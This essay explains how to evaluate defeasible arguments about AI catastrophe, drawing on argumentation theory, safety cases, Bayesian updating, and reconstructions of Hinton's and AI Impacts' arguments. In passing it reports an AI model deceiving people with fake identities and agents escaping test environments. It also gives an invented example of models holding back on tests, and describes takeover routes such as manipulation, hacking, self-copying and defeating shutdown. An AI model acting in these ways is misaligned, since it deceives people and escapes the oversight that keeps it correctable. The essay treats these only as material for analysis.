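# How to evaluate defeasible arguments for and against AI catastrophe

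## What a defeasible argument is and why proof is the wrong test

The premises of a defeasible argument give good reason to accept its conclusion but do not guarantee it, so new information can overturn the conclusion even if every premise stays true. Most arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe are defeasible. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nobody has observed such an event, so people on both sides reason from what they know about present AI systems, earlier technologies and other species. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers have developed methods for judging this kind of reasoning, and these apply to arguments on either side.

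Two short arguments from a 2026 conference in Las Vegas can serve as examples. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, said there that people will not keep control of smarter AI systems by outthinking them, according to Egan's CNN report *Godfather of AI*. His full argument is that AI systems are becoming smarter than people, that a less intelligent party generally cannot control a more intelligent one, and that people will therefore probably lose control of AI. Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs, objected to "doomerism" on a panel with him. She described AI as a powerful tool that does harm if people do not use it in the right way. Li did not draw a conclusion about extinction from this, but her remark can be extended to argue that AI is a tool, that tools do harm through the people who use them, and that AI will therefore not take control from anyone by itself.

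Neither argument is a proof. Fortune (2025) quotes Hinton on the one exception he knows to his own rule, a baby controlling its more intelligent mother. If AI systems could come to care for people as a mother cares for her baby, his premises could be true and his conclusion false. The tool argument has a similar gap. Egan also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found an Anthropic model using fake identities, unprompted, to deceive real people. So AI may be a tool in some sense and still, unlike a hammer, do things that its users didn't intend. Yet both arguments give some support to their conclusions. Someone who had never considered the question would have reason to worry after hearing only Hinton's argument, and some reason to relax after hearing only the other.

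### Deductive and defeasible arguments

An argument is deductive when nobody can accept its premises and deny its conclusion without contradiction. For example, if all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then the bird is white. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock contrasts this with an observer who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. The observer then sees a black swan in Australia and has to give up the conclusion, even though every earlier sighting was accurate.

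The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". The word "defeasible" entered philosophy from the law. In the late 1940s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that even when a case meets the standard definition of a contract, a judge may find some exceptional circumstance that defeats the claim that a contract exists. Pollock gives the everyday examples of believing that a wall is grey because it looks grey and expecting dropped keys to fall. The encyclopedia notes that predictions always rest on defeasible reasoning, because a forecaster has to presume that no unknown factor will interfere with the known ones. Any claim about what AI will do to the world, reassuring or alarming, is therefore defeasible.

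Adding a premise can make a defeasible argument deductive. If we add to Hinton's argument the premise that a less intelligent party never controls a more intelligent one, the conclusion necessarily follows. But the added premise is false if babies control their mothers, so the doubt has only moved from the inference to the premise. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, discuss this approach but prefer to leave some inferences openly defeasible, partly because people do jump to conclusions and then argue about them. They observe that a critic has nothing to attack in a mathematical proof from axioms, but in real life the grounds for a conclusion may be open to dispute or may not settle the matter.

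### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued against treating formal proof as the model for all good reasoning. He thought a mathematical solution, however elegant, "could hardly be less representative" of the arguments people use. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out the six parts of an argument that Toulmin distinguished, using his example of a man named Harry.

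Suppose someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The fact that Harry was born in Bermuda is the data. The warrant is the general rule that is supposed to justify the step from the data to the claim, here that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The backing is whatever shows that the warrant holds, in this case the nationality statutes. Because the warrant holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably". The rebuttal consists of the circumstances that would set the warrant aside, such as Harry's parents being aliens or Harry having become an American.

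The two AI arguments can be divided into parts in the same way, but neither speaker stated all the backing and rebuttals, so the reader has to supply the rest.

| Part | Harry | Loss of control | AI as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | People will lose control of AI | AI will not take control from people |
| Data | He was born in Bermuda | AI systems are becoming smarter than people | People build AI and use it for their own ends |
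| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | A less intelligent party generally cannot control a more intelligent one | Tools generally do harm only through the people who wield them |
| Backing | Nationality statutes | Comparisons between humans and other animals | Experience with earlier technologies |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Probably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he became an American | The smarter party cares for the weaker one | The tool acts in ways that nobody directed |

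The row for backing deserves the most attention. Toulmin noticed that different fields back their warrants differently. A system of classification supports the rule that a whale is a mammal, and statutes support the rule about Bermudans. The backing for both AI arguments comes from cases that do not include any AI system smarter than people, and readers can't see this weakness until someone writes the warrant down.

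Toulmin also distinguished a datum from the absence of a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one way that presumption could fail. Similarly, evidence that AI systems do not care about people would strengthen Hinton's argument a good deal by removing one way it could fail, but by itself it would be little evidence of who ends up in control.

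### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in an argument. Pollock recognised two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Our observer of white swans gets one when Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that not all swans are white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises do not support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Suppose Simon, whom she trusts, then tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still happen to be right about swans, but she no longer has a reason to believe him or to give up her conclusion that all swans are white.

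Later work added undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a premise or a piece of evidence. Prakken uses all three names in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*. Modgil and Prakken give an everyday example. John was in Holland Park this morning and Holland Park is in London, so John was in London. Jan then reports that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. The conclusion must be true if the premises are, but Jan's report is a reason to doubt the first premise. Safety engineers use the same vocabulary. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, treats the presence of a hazard as a rebutting defeater for the claim that a system is safe.

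Each kind calls for a different reply, and much confusion about AI comes from mixing them up. Evidence that AI progress will stall below human level would undermine Hinton's argument. The case of the mother and baby would undercut it if someone could show that AI systems can be made to resemble the mother. A control method that demonstrably works on systems smarter than its users would rebut it. A critic who finds an exception to Hinton's rule has therefore weakened one reason to expect a loss of control, but has not yet given a reason to expect that people will stay in control. Likewise, agents that act without direction remove the reassurance offered by the tool argument, but their existence is far from establishing that they will cause a catastrophe.

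### Schemes and critical questions

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of defeasible argument. In *Argumentation Schemes*, Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) refer to a list of more than sixty, including argument from analogy, from expert opinion and from cause to effect. Argument from cause to effect has this form: generally, if A occurs, B will occur; A occurs in this case; therefore, B will occur in this case. Hinton's argument loosely fits this scheme, with growing intelligence as A and escape from control as B.

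Each scheme has its own critical questions, the standard questions that a speaker using it must be able to answer for the argument to keep its force. For a causal argument, one such question is whether something else might prevent the effect. Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, describe how the burden moves between speaker and listener. A speaker who offers a good argument that fits a recognised scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and a listener who still rejects the conclusion must give a reason. If the listener asks a critical question, the burden can move back to the speaker, and the presumption lapses until the speaker answers.

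Godden and Walton base the listener's obligation on a point from the argumentation theorist J. Anthony Blair. If someone accepts the premises, agrees that the pattern is reasonable and can't name an exception, but still refuses to accept the conclusion, they must believe in an exception for which there is no evidence. That is a kind of inconsistency, though milder than denying the conclusion of a deductive argument.

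Another theorist, Pinto, disputed that schemes have this authority. Many arguments fit a scheme but create no presumption, because a premise is unacceptable or the general rule is a bad one. On his view, evaluating an argument takes a person's judgment. Godden and Walton reply that the same is true of deductive logic, where a valid argument with a false premise doesn't establish its conclusion, yet nobody abandons validity as a standard for that reason. The reply seems right, but Pinto's warning still matters in practice, because someone who has identified the scheme knows which questions to ask but still has to find the answers. Even good answers to every critical question are not enough, since the questions cover only the common ways in which that type of argument goes wrong. Godden and Walton conclude that an evaluation can be final only relative to a given body of information. Because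 AI changes so quickly, that information may be out of date within a few months.

### Safety cases

Engineers have long written such arguments down as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Car makers, health services and others have since adopted them. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future AI systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

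*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for engineers to handle objections to an assurance case. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to the exact claim, step or piece of evidence it concerns, even if the doubt is at first only a vague feeling that something is missing. Until somebody investigates it, that part of the case counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on it. The investigator then records a refutation, a change to the argument or the system, or an open decision to accept the flaw as a small remaining risk. Refuted objections can stay in the file as commentary, so that later readers with the same worry can find the answer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a similar kind of objection to a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming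 (an AI system covertly pursuing its own aims). Outside reviewers objected that the case's headline claim was broader than the argument beneath it, and the paper's remedy was to narrow the claim or add the missing arguments.

Bloomfield and colleagues set a high standard, "indefeasible confidence", by which they mean confidence that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change the judgement. This standard still falls short of proof, since it lets a case keep residual doubts. These are defeaters that someone has examined and knowingly left in place because their risk is small enough.

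The practice has its critics. A company that writes the safety case for its own product wants a particular answer, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls for opponents who read the case to find gaps. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", meaning documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and complain that AI developers tend to argue for safety at the point of release instead of throughout development. These are serious complaints about how people write safety cases, but they give no reason to stop recording objections, which is just as useful for claims of danger. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried a version of the method on the argument for AI catastrophe in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

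### How far evidence should move a belief

Defeaters show where an argument is open to attack. How far a piece of evidence should change a person's mind is a separate matter, and Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule in odds form is then:

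posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with H for the claim and E for the evidence,

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. We can derive the rule by writing the ordinary form of Bayes' rule for the claim and for its denial, then dividing the first by the second, which cancels out the overall probability of the evidence.

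In this invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model has a dangerous ability. Her test flags 80% of the models that have the ability and 20% of those that lack it. If the test flags the new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability rises to 4/13, or about 31%. If the model passes, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, the odds fall to 1:36, and the probability drops to about 3%. Either result should change her estimate considerably, even though it doesn't prove whether the model has the ability.

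An undercutting defeater removes the support that a piece of evidence seemed to give. Suppose the model passes, and the assessor then learns that models with the ability often recognise the test and hold back, so that 80% of them pass, the same rate as models without it. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1, and her probability that the model is dangerous returns to 10%, where it was before the test.

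In these terms, proof would be evidence that could not occur if the claim were false. The denominator of the likelihood ratio would be zero, so the posterior odds would be infinite. Nobody has evidence like that about the long-run effects of AI.

### What goes wrong when people demand proof

Many people ask for something close to proof anyway. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a personal blog post, reserves the term "existential risk" for dangers with "a proven threat model and clear evidence", such as nuclear war. A reader commenting in the newsletter Human Progress places the burden of proof on those who call intelligence too dangerous to pursue. Hinton comes closer to asking for proof of safety. Fortune reports that he compares humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be "very sure" that the grown animal will not want to kill him. None of them quite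 insists on certainty. The blogger would accept a specific danger with a non-negligible probability, and Hinton asks only for worry. Either demand becomes a problem when it turns into a demand for proof.

Suppose two regulators both know that AI agents have broken out of their test environments and hacked other systems, and that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. One regulator permits every system until somebody proves it dangerous, and the other forbids every system until somebody proves it safe. Neither will get proof in time. Only the extinction itself could conclusively prove that AI will cause human extinction, and proof that a system is safe would have to cover every user, every setting and every later modification. Because neither regulator will act on anything less than proof, the first will approve every system and the second will approve none. The choice of who must provide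 proof therefore settles the decision before anyone looks at the evidence.

Requiring proof discards useful information about probability. Fortune quotes Hinton as putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he calls a "wild guess", and as saying that nearly all experts would agree the figure is above 1% and below 99%. No one whose estimate falls in that range has proof either way. Someone at 2% and someone at 90% would therefore fail both regulators' tests, though they have very different reasons for action.

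A related mistake is to treat the lack of proof as evidence. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticizes the inference from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine". It is no better to infer "it will end badly" from "nobody can show that it is safe".

It can still be reasonable to place the burden of argument on one side. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for demonstrating safety, and developers know the most about their own systems and are best placed to test them. They would demonstrate safety through structured arguments and evidence-backed analyses, which they can produce. Such a burden is workable as long as a strong enough defeasible argument would meet it, and how strong the argument must be depends on what is at stake.

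### The steps of an evaluation

An assessor can evaluate an argument for or against AI catastrophe in the following order. She writes down the exact claim, including what it covers and by when, and fills in the premises and warrants that the arguer left unstated. She then identifies the scheme behind each step and asks its critical questions. She lists as defeaters every question without a good answer and any other objection she can find or get from an opponent, noting whether each one rebuts, undercuts or undermines. She settles them one at a time by refuting the objection, repairing the argument or knowingly leaving some doubt. An objection she cannot settle in any of these ways counts against the argument. She then estimates her confidence, which is the probability she now assigns to the claim, using likelihood ratios where the evidence allows. Finally, she compares that confidence with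 the confidence her decision requires.

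## Stating the claim and finding the hidden premises

People arguing about AI catastrophe often have different claims in mind. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk interchangeably. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini criticises the focus on existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI*, but moves between lethal weapons, harm to individuals and structural violence. Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, takes the risk of extinction seriously and appears to treat three such terms as synonyms in a single article. Before looking at any reasons, an assessor should therefore settle what counts as a catastrophe, which AI systems the claim covers, and by what date and under what conditions the catastrophe would happen.

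The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on which outcomes count as one. Swoboda and colleagues limit existential risk to human extinction because most of the public argument is about extinction, though they note that philosophers also include the permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopias. If catastrophe means either extinction or a permanent loss of human control, it is at least as likely as extinction alone. The broader definition also makes it harder to show that AI will not cause a catastrophe, because an argument that rules out only extinction leaves open a permanent loss of control.

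The systems matter because AI could lead to disaster in more than one way. People might cause one by accident or misuse, for instance with a pathogen that AI helped them design, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Swoboda and colleagues point out that rogue-AI scenarios typically assume AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Misuse doesn't require AI this capable, so evidence that such AI is a long way off should reassure someone worried about rogue AI much more than someone worried about pathogens.

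A catastrophe by 2040 would also count as a catastrophe by 2100, so a later deadline makes the claim of danger easier to support and the claim of safety harder. A prediction of catastrophe with no date can never turn out false, because its author can always ask for more time.

### "Will", "would" and "could"

Three claims that sound alike need different evidence. "AI will cause a catastrophe" is a forecast. It needs evidence that someone will build dangerous systems and that every precaution will fail, so it depends on what companies and governments decide to do. "If companies build superhuman AI with current methods, it would cause a catastrophe" needs evidence only about the methods. A worldwide ban on superhuman AI would falsify the forecast but would not affect this conditional claim. "AI could cause a catastrophe" needs only one way it could happen that nothing we know of would prevent.

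A claim can never be more probable than another claim that follows from it. If AI will cause a catastrophe then it could cause one, so "could" deserves at least as much confidence as "will". The conditional claim is related to the forecast by a formula. Let C be a catastrophe by 2100, and let M be the event that companies build superhuman AI with current methods before then:

P(C) = P(M) × P(C|M) + P(not-M) × P(C|not-M)

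Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor thinks M is 50% likely, and that a catastrophe is 40% likely if M happens and 2% likely otherwise. Her forecast is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21, or 21%. She can be almost twice as confident in the conditional claim as in the forecast, because she no longer has to guess what companies will do. A conditional claim gets this higher probability only when the condition makes the catastrophe more likely.

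A claim as weak as "this could happen" is true of so many things that it rarely helps anyone decide what to do. The sensible choice is the weakest claim that would still affect the decision.

The research group AI Impacts has published one argument at three strengths. An early draft of its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* concludes that there is "some chance" of a future that goes against people's long-run interests. A later version concludes that AI systems will control most of the future. The detailed page, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), concludes that superhuman AI would probably bring about a future as bad as extinction "by default", meaning without further special effort to prevent it. A critic who shows that such efforts will probably succeed has answered the second version but barely weakened the other two.

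### Two ways to complete an argument

Once the claim is fixed, the assessor has to find the premises the author left unstated. One way is to add premises until every step is deductive. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires this of safety cases. In its method, each step's sub-claims must entail the claim above them when combined with a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step holds.

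Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot cause a catastrophe because it cannot help make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or copy itself to outside computers. This inference is deductive only if we add the side-claim that these, separately or in combination, are the only routes to catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of an engineer who argues for a system's safety hazard by hazard. She needs the side-claim that she has identified every hazard, and might support it with evidence that she diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis.

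Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "natural language deductivism" for an argument that has the form of a proof but whose premises, and therefore its conclusion, are only "reasonable or plausible". Because the premises must entail the conclusion, no assumption needed to reach it can be left unstated. If the sub-claims merely "strongly suggest" the claim above them, they argue, then either the step is a fallacy or a sub-claim is missing, and the gap may conceal a safety flaw.

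But anyone can satisfy the rule without learning anything, because adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by requiring a written justification for each step. They wrote mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, where they expect near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands advanced AI that well, so a side-claim like "these are the only routes to catastrophe" will often remain in doubt, though writing it down is still useful.

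The other way is to leave the step defeasible, name its scheme and ask the critical questions. Godden and Walton treat the scheme as a model to compare with the text. The analyst uses the stated premises and the wording to guess which scheme an author is using, such as argument from analogy, and drops the guess if the author would clearly reject something that scheme requires. Pinto objected that analysts can recognise a scheme only after they have supplied the missing premises. Godden and Walton partly agree, but reply that the stated premises are often enough for a first guess, and that the scheme then shows what else the argument depends on.

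Schemes make it easier to be fair to an author. If someone says that smarter parties generally win, a scheme can keep the word "generally" rather than treat the claim as "always". Unlike deductive reconstructions, many schemes also come with critical questions about the usual ways arguments of that type fail.

### Lumer's criticism of schemes

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, thinks the scheme approach is unsound. The standard collection, by the philosopher Douglas Walton and two co-authors, has 104 schemes including variants. Lumer judges 79 of them invalid, meaning that someone can fill in the scheme correctly without guaranteeing that the conclusion is true, probably true or close to the truth. He believes simple additions would repair 18 of the 79. Another 57, including nearly all the schemes for arguing from analogy, have no easy repair.

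Lumer's main complaint is that the schemes leave out the general rule that would connect the premises to the conclusion. Only one critical question in the collection asks for a missing premise, and almost half the schemes have no critical questions. Lumer accepts that the questions help readers look for weak points, but he denies that a successful exchange of questions and answers can make an argument good, since a bad argument is just as bad when a gullible listener raises no objection.

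Lumer illustrates his alternative with the scheme for arguing from a source who is in a position to know. In Walton's version, the source is in a position to know about a subject and asserts something about it, so the assertion is true. Lumer adds the premises that the source is honest, that honest people are right about 95% of the time on matters within their competence, and that the listener has no better relevant information. The conclusion becomes that the assertion is 95% probable. Walton had rejected probabilistic versions because two well-placed sources may contradict each other, which would make both a statement and its denial more than 50% probable. Lumer's last premise avoids this problem because, once the second source speaks, the listener has better information and can no longer use the original argument.

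Walton and his co-authors had offered defences before Lumer's article appeared. Godden and Walton derive the critical questions from the general standards that premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Lumer replies that Walton and his co-authors never explain what makes premises sufficient. Walton and Sartor (2013) justify schemes by their purpose, which is to guide people with limited time and knowledge towards true beliefs and good choices. Lumer welcomes that aim, but objects that Walton and Sartor justify only one scheme, argument from expert opinion, and only in outline.

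Lumer's count of 79 invalid schemes is less damaging than it looks, because he holds them to a stricter standard than Walton set. A scheme can help show what an author has in mind without guaranteeing the conclusion. But Lumer is right about the missing rule, and arguments about AI usually depend mostly on that rule. His own repair depends on the premise that the listener has no better information, which an assessor can check by using critical questions to look for exceptions. So she can use both methods, first adding premises until the steps are deductive, which makes the general rules explicit, and then testing each rule with the critical questions for its scheme.

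### An argument for catastrophe, line by line

The argument from "competent non-aligned agents" comes first among the ten on the AI Impacts list. An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals autonomously, and a non-aligned agent is one whose goals conflict with human welfare or values. In short form, the argument is:

1. People will build AI systems that are agents.
2. People will not work out how to give such systems goals that are compatible with human welfare and values.
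3. These systems will be highly competent, through design or selection, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. Therefore AI systems will control most of the future and direct it against human welfare or values.

The conclusion does not follow yet. Line 2 is about what people will know how to do, so it leaves open whether anyone will build powerful agents without that knowledge, and whether the resulting goals will be disastrous or only slightly wrong. Line 3 infers power from competence without a rule connecting them. The longer AI Impacts page fills some of these gaps, and its objections point to others. The table below gives a fuller set of premises, each with the listed objection that bears most directly on it.

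| Premise | In the short version? | Listed objection |
|---|---|---|
| People will develop AI at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks, and much better at some | No | None |
| Nobody will make a further special effort to reduce the risk | No | None |
| Some of these systems will pursue goals persistently enough to seek control | Partly | Useful agents may be no more single-minded than horses |
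| Their goals, if achieved, will be as bad for people as extinction | Partly | Human goals vary too, and AI goals may fall within that range |
| They will far outperform people who have the best available tools, including other AI | Partly | People with such tools may keep up, and some tasks leave little room to do better |
| Greater competence eventually outweighs the other sources of power | No | Many other things bring power, and AI may not have them in abundance |
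| There will be enough badly motivated systems to decide the outcome | No | This depends on quantities that nobody has measured |

AI Impacts gives several reasons for the premise about bad goals. Nobody has a full description of what any human wants, so it is hard to write down a goal that is both useful and safe. Useful but dangerous goals are easy to specify. For example, "increase this company's revenue" might be profitable for a while, until a powerful system pursued it with no ethics beyond obeying the laws that were too expensive to break. Training may also produce a different goal from the one the developers intended. One commenter on the list replied that present AI models already understand human motivation quite well. This weakens the point about describing what people want, but not the point about training, because a system can understand a goal without sharing it.

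AI Impacts describes two routes for the final stage. A system might destroy humanity quickly, after a burst of self-improvement or with a highly destructive technology, or AI systems might gradually accumulate power and resources until people no longer control the future. Either route is enough for the argument, so a critic who shows that no AI will improve itself explosively still has to address the gradual route.

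Another listed objection applies to the whole argument. Corporations also pursue goals, often more competently than any individual, and their goals can conflict with human welfare, yet most people do not consider them an existential risk. If the same reasoning gives a false conclusion about corporations, the argument must depend on some premise specific to AI, and its defenders should say which. One commenter responded that large corporations might well threaten humanity if nobody kept them in check, and cited the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed 3,787 people. The commenter also suggested that the checks might fail for AI because an organisation with vast intelligence could find the loopholes in any system of rules. This may distinguish AI from corporations, but it relies on the premise that competence outweighs other sources of power, which AI Impacts regards as unexplained.

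AI Impacts calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and the probability of its conclusion "non-negligible". That seems fair, provided readers remember the premise that nobody makes a special effort. AI Impacts includes this premise because it wants to inform decisions about whether to make such an effort. A forecast would instead need a premise about how much people will do and how well it will work. Multiplying the probabilities of the seven premises could also mislead, since the premises are not independent.

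### Three arguments against existential risk

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that critics of the existential-risk debate make in the popular media. They aim for a plausible version of each and don't claim that any particular critic would accept every line.

The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does today. One premise in the reconstruction is that this talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, leads technology executives to dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The next premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

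For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. On legislation, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They also identify a hidden premise, that attention is zero-sum, so more concern for the future must mean less for the present. They find the argument largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible.

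Their evidence ends in 2024, and newer laws could change the findings. A more basic problem with using this argument against AI catastrophe is that its conclusion is about the effects of a conversation. That conversation could be harmful whether or not AI will cause human extinction.

The argument from human frailty is about where to spend money and effort. Its reconstruction has five premises and intermediate steps:

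1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, which includes ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and similar failings.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If lines 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

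The conclusion is that there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues doubt line 5, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. They also challenge line 1 by imagining scattered researchers who each act reasonably but whose results are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that combining results without due care is itself a human failing. But on such a broad definition, every harm from any technology comes from human frailty, so line 1 is trivially true and gives no guidance about what to do. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that better human conduct could prevent many serious risks, but that the claim about resources is unconvincing.

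The checkpoints argument is more hopeful. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer, "don't build one", applies to the first checkpoint.

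Swoboda and colleagues are sceptical of every checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists. They expect such a system to earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and store backup copies of itself. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but find that it depends on two hidden premises. The first is that people can recognise when they are about to build something dangerous, and the second is that they will cooperate to stop everyone from building it. AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, which counts against the first premise. The second is in doubt because no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in a 2023 open letter. The response to one letter is weak evidence of how labs would act if they could see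 the danger for themselves, though competition would still give them a reason to play it down.

The conclusion of this argument, that people *could* prevent a catastrophe, is also weaker than it sounds. Most of those who worry about AI agree with it, since otherwise they would have little reason to campaign. To reassure anyone, the argument's defenders need to show that people *will* intervene in time.

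### How reconstruction goes wrong

An analyst who fills in missing premises can easily end up evaluating an argument that nobody made. One common mistake is to add a premise stronger than the author needs. The sign of this is a counterexample that the author could accept while keeping the conclusion almost unchanged. Line 1 of the frailty argument may be an example. Several of the critics behind it said only that human error and misuse are the more pressing danger, which allows for a few exceptions. If the line read "most existential risk from AI depends on human frailty", the scattered researchers would no longer refute it, and the conclusion would shrink to saying that most of the effort should go to human failings. An analyst can find the right strength by gradually weakening a premise until the step stops working, then keeping the last version that worked.

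Another mistake is to let a term change its meaning between steps. AI Impacts calls a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Horses and people fit this definition, and there are good economic reasons to build AI systems that fit it too. But the later steps require systems that pursue an objective relentlessly and seek power to achieve it. Some theorists hold that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to seek power (instrumental convergence), but that is a further premise. AI Impacts raises the problem itself, and remarks that an ordinary horse is plausibly worth much more than one that zealously optimised for something. To detect such a shift, the analyst can replace the term with its definition throughout and check whether the evidence still supports each step. If it doesn't, she should use two different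 terms and add a premise that connects them.

A premise can also restate the conclusion. One premise of the checkpoints argument is that people who reach a checkpoint have the opportunity to intervene and prevent or reduce the risk. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these opportunities. The sign of this problem is that nobody who doubted the conclusion would grant the premise. A better premise would be one we could test separately with evidence, for example that developers will notice dangerous abilities at least six months before anyone can use them.

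Swoboda and colleagues come close to making the same mistake in their reply. They define a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, including planning and persuasion, and infer that it would probably defeat attempts to shut it down. By definition, it would be better than people at planning an escape, but that doesn't settle whether any plan would succeed against people who control the electricity supply, just as the best chess player in the world can lose after starting without a queen.

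## Arguments from analogy and from general theory

After writing out an argument's premises, an assessor can ask what supports the general rules among them. When those rules are about AI systems that nobody has built yet, the support usually comes from a case that seems similar, such as human evolution or the spread of electricity, or from a general theory of how agents behave. Both kinds of support are weaker than direct observation, but how much weaker depends on details the assessor can check.

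### The scheme for analogy

Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, calls the familiar case the source and the new case the target. His scheme has two premises and a conclusion:

- Generally, the source is similar to the target.
- A is true in the source.
- Therefore, A is true in the target.

The critical questions are whether differences between the cases undermine the similarity, whether A is the right conclusion even about the source case, and whether another similar case supports a different conclusion. Walton calls an argument from such a case a counter-analogy.

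Any two things are similar in some way, so an argument from analogy needs a similarity that is relevant to its conclusion. Walton borrows a textbook example in which Lucy expects a new Chevrolet to use little petrol because her friend Tom's does. Her argument is stronger if the two cars have the same weight and tyres, but not if they both have tinted windows. She can't just count the shared features, because each one matters only as much as it affects petrol consumption.

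Two cases can be similar in the relevant way without looking alike. Walton describes a lawsuit over the contamination of Karen Silkwood, a technician who worked with plutonium for the Kerr-McGee Corporation. Her family's lawyer, Gerry Spence, compared the company to a man whose lion escapes from a good cage and eats people. Plutonium looks nothing like a lion, but in both cases someone keeps a dangerous thing, it gets out despite the precautions, and it hurts somebody. The law makes the owner pay whenever this happens, and the jury found Kerr-McGee liable for more than ten million dollars. Spence could rely on a legal rule that covered both cases, but a prediction about AI needs a shared cause, so whatever produced the outcome in the source case must also be present in the AI case.

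### Evolution as a model of training

People use human evolution to support two conclusions about AI. The first is that rewarding good behaviour in training might produce an AI system that cares about something else. Natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who care about food, sex and friendship and who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this comparison in their book, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they offer it in place of evidence.

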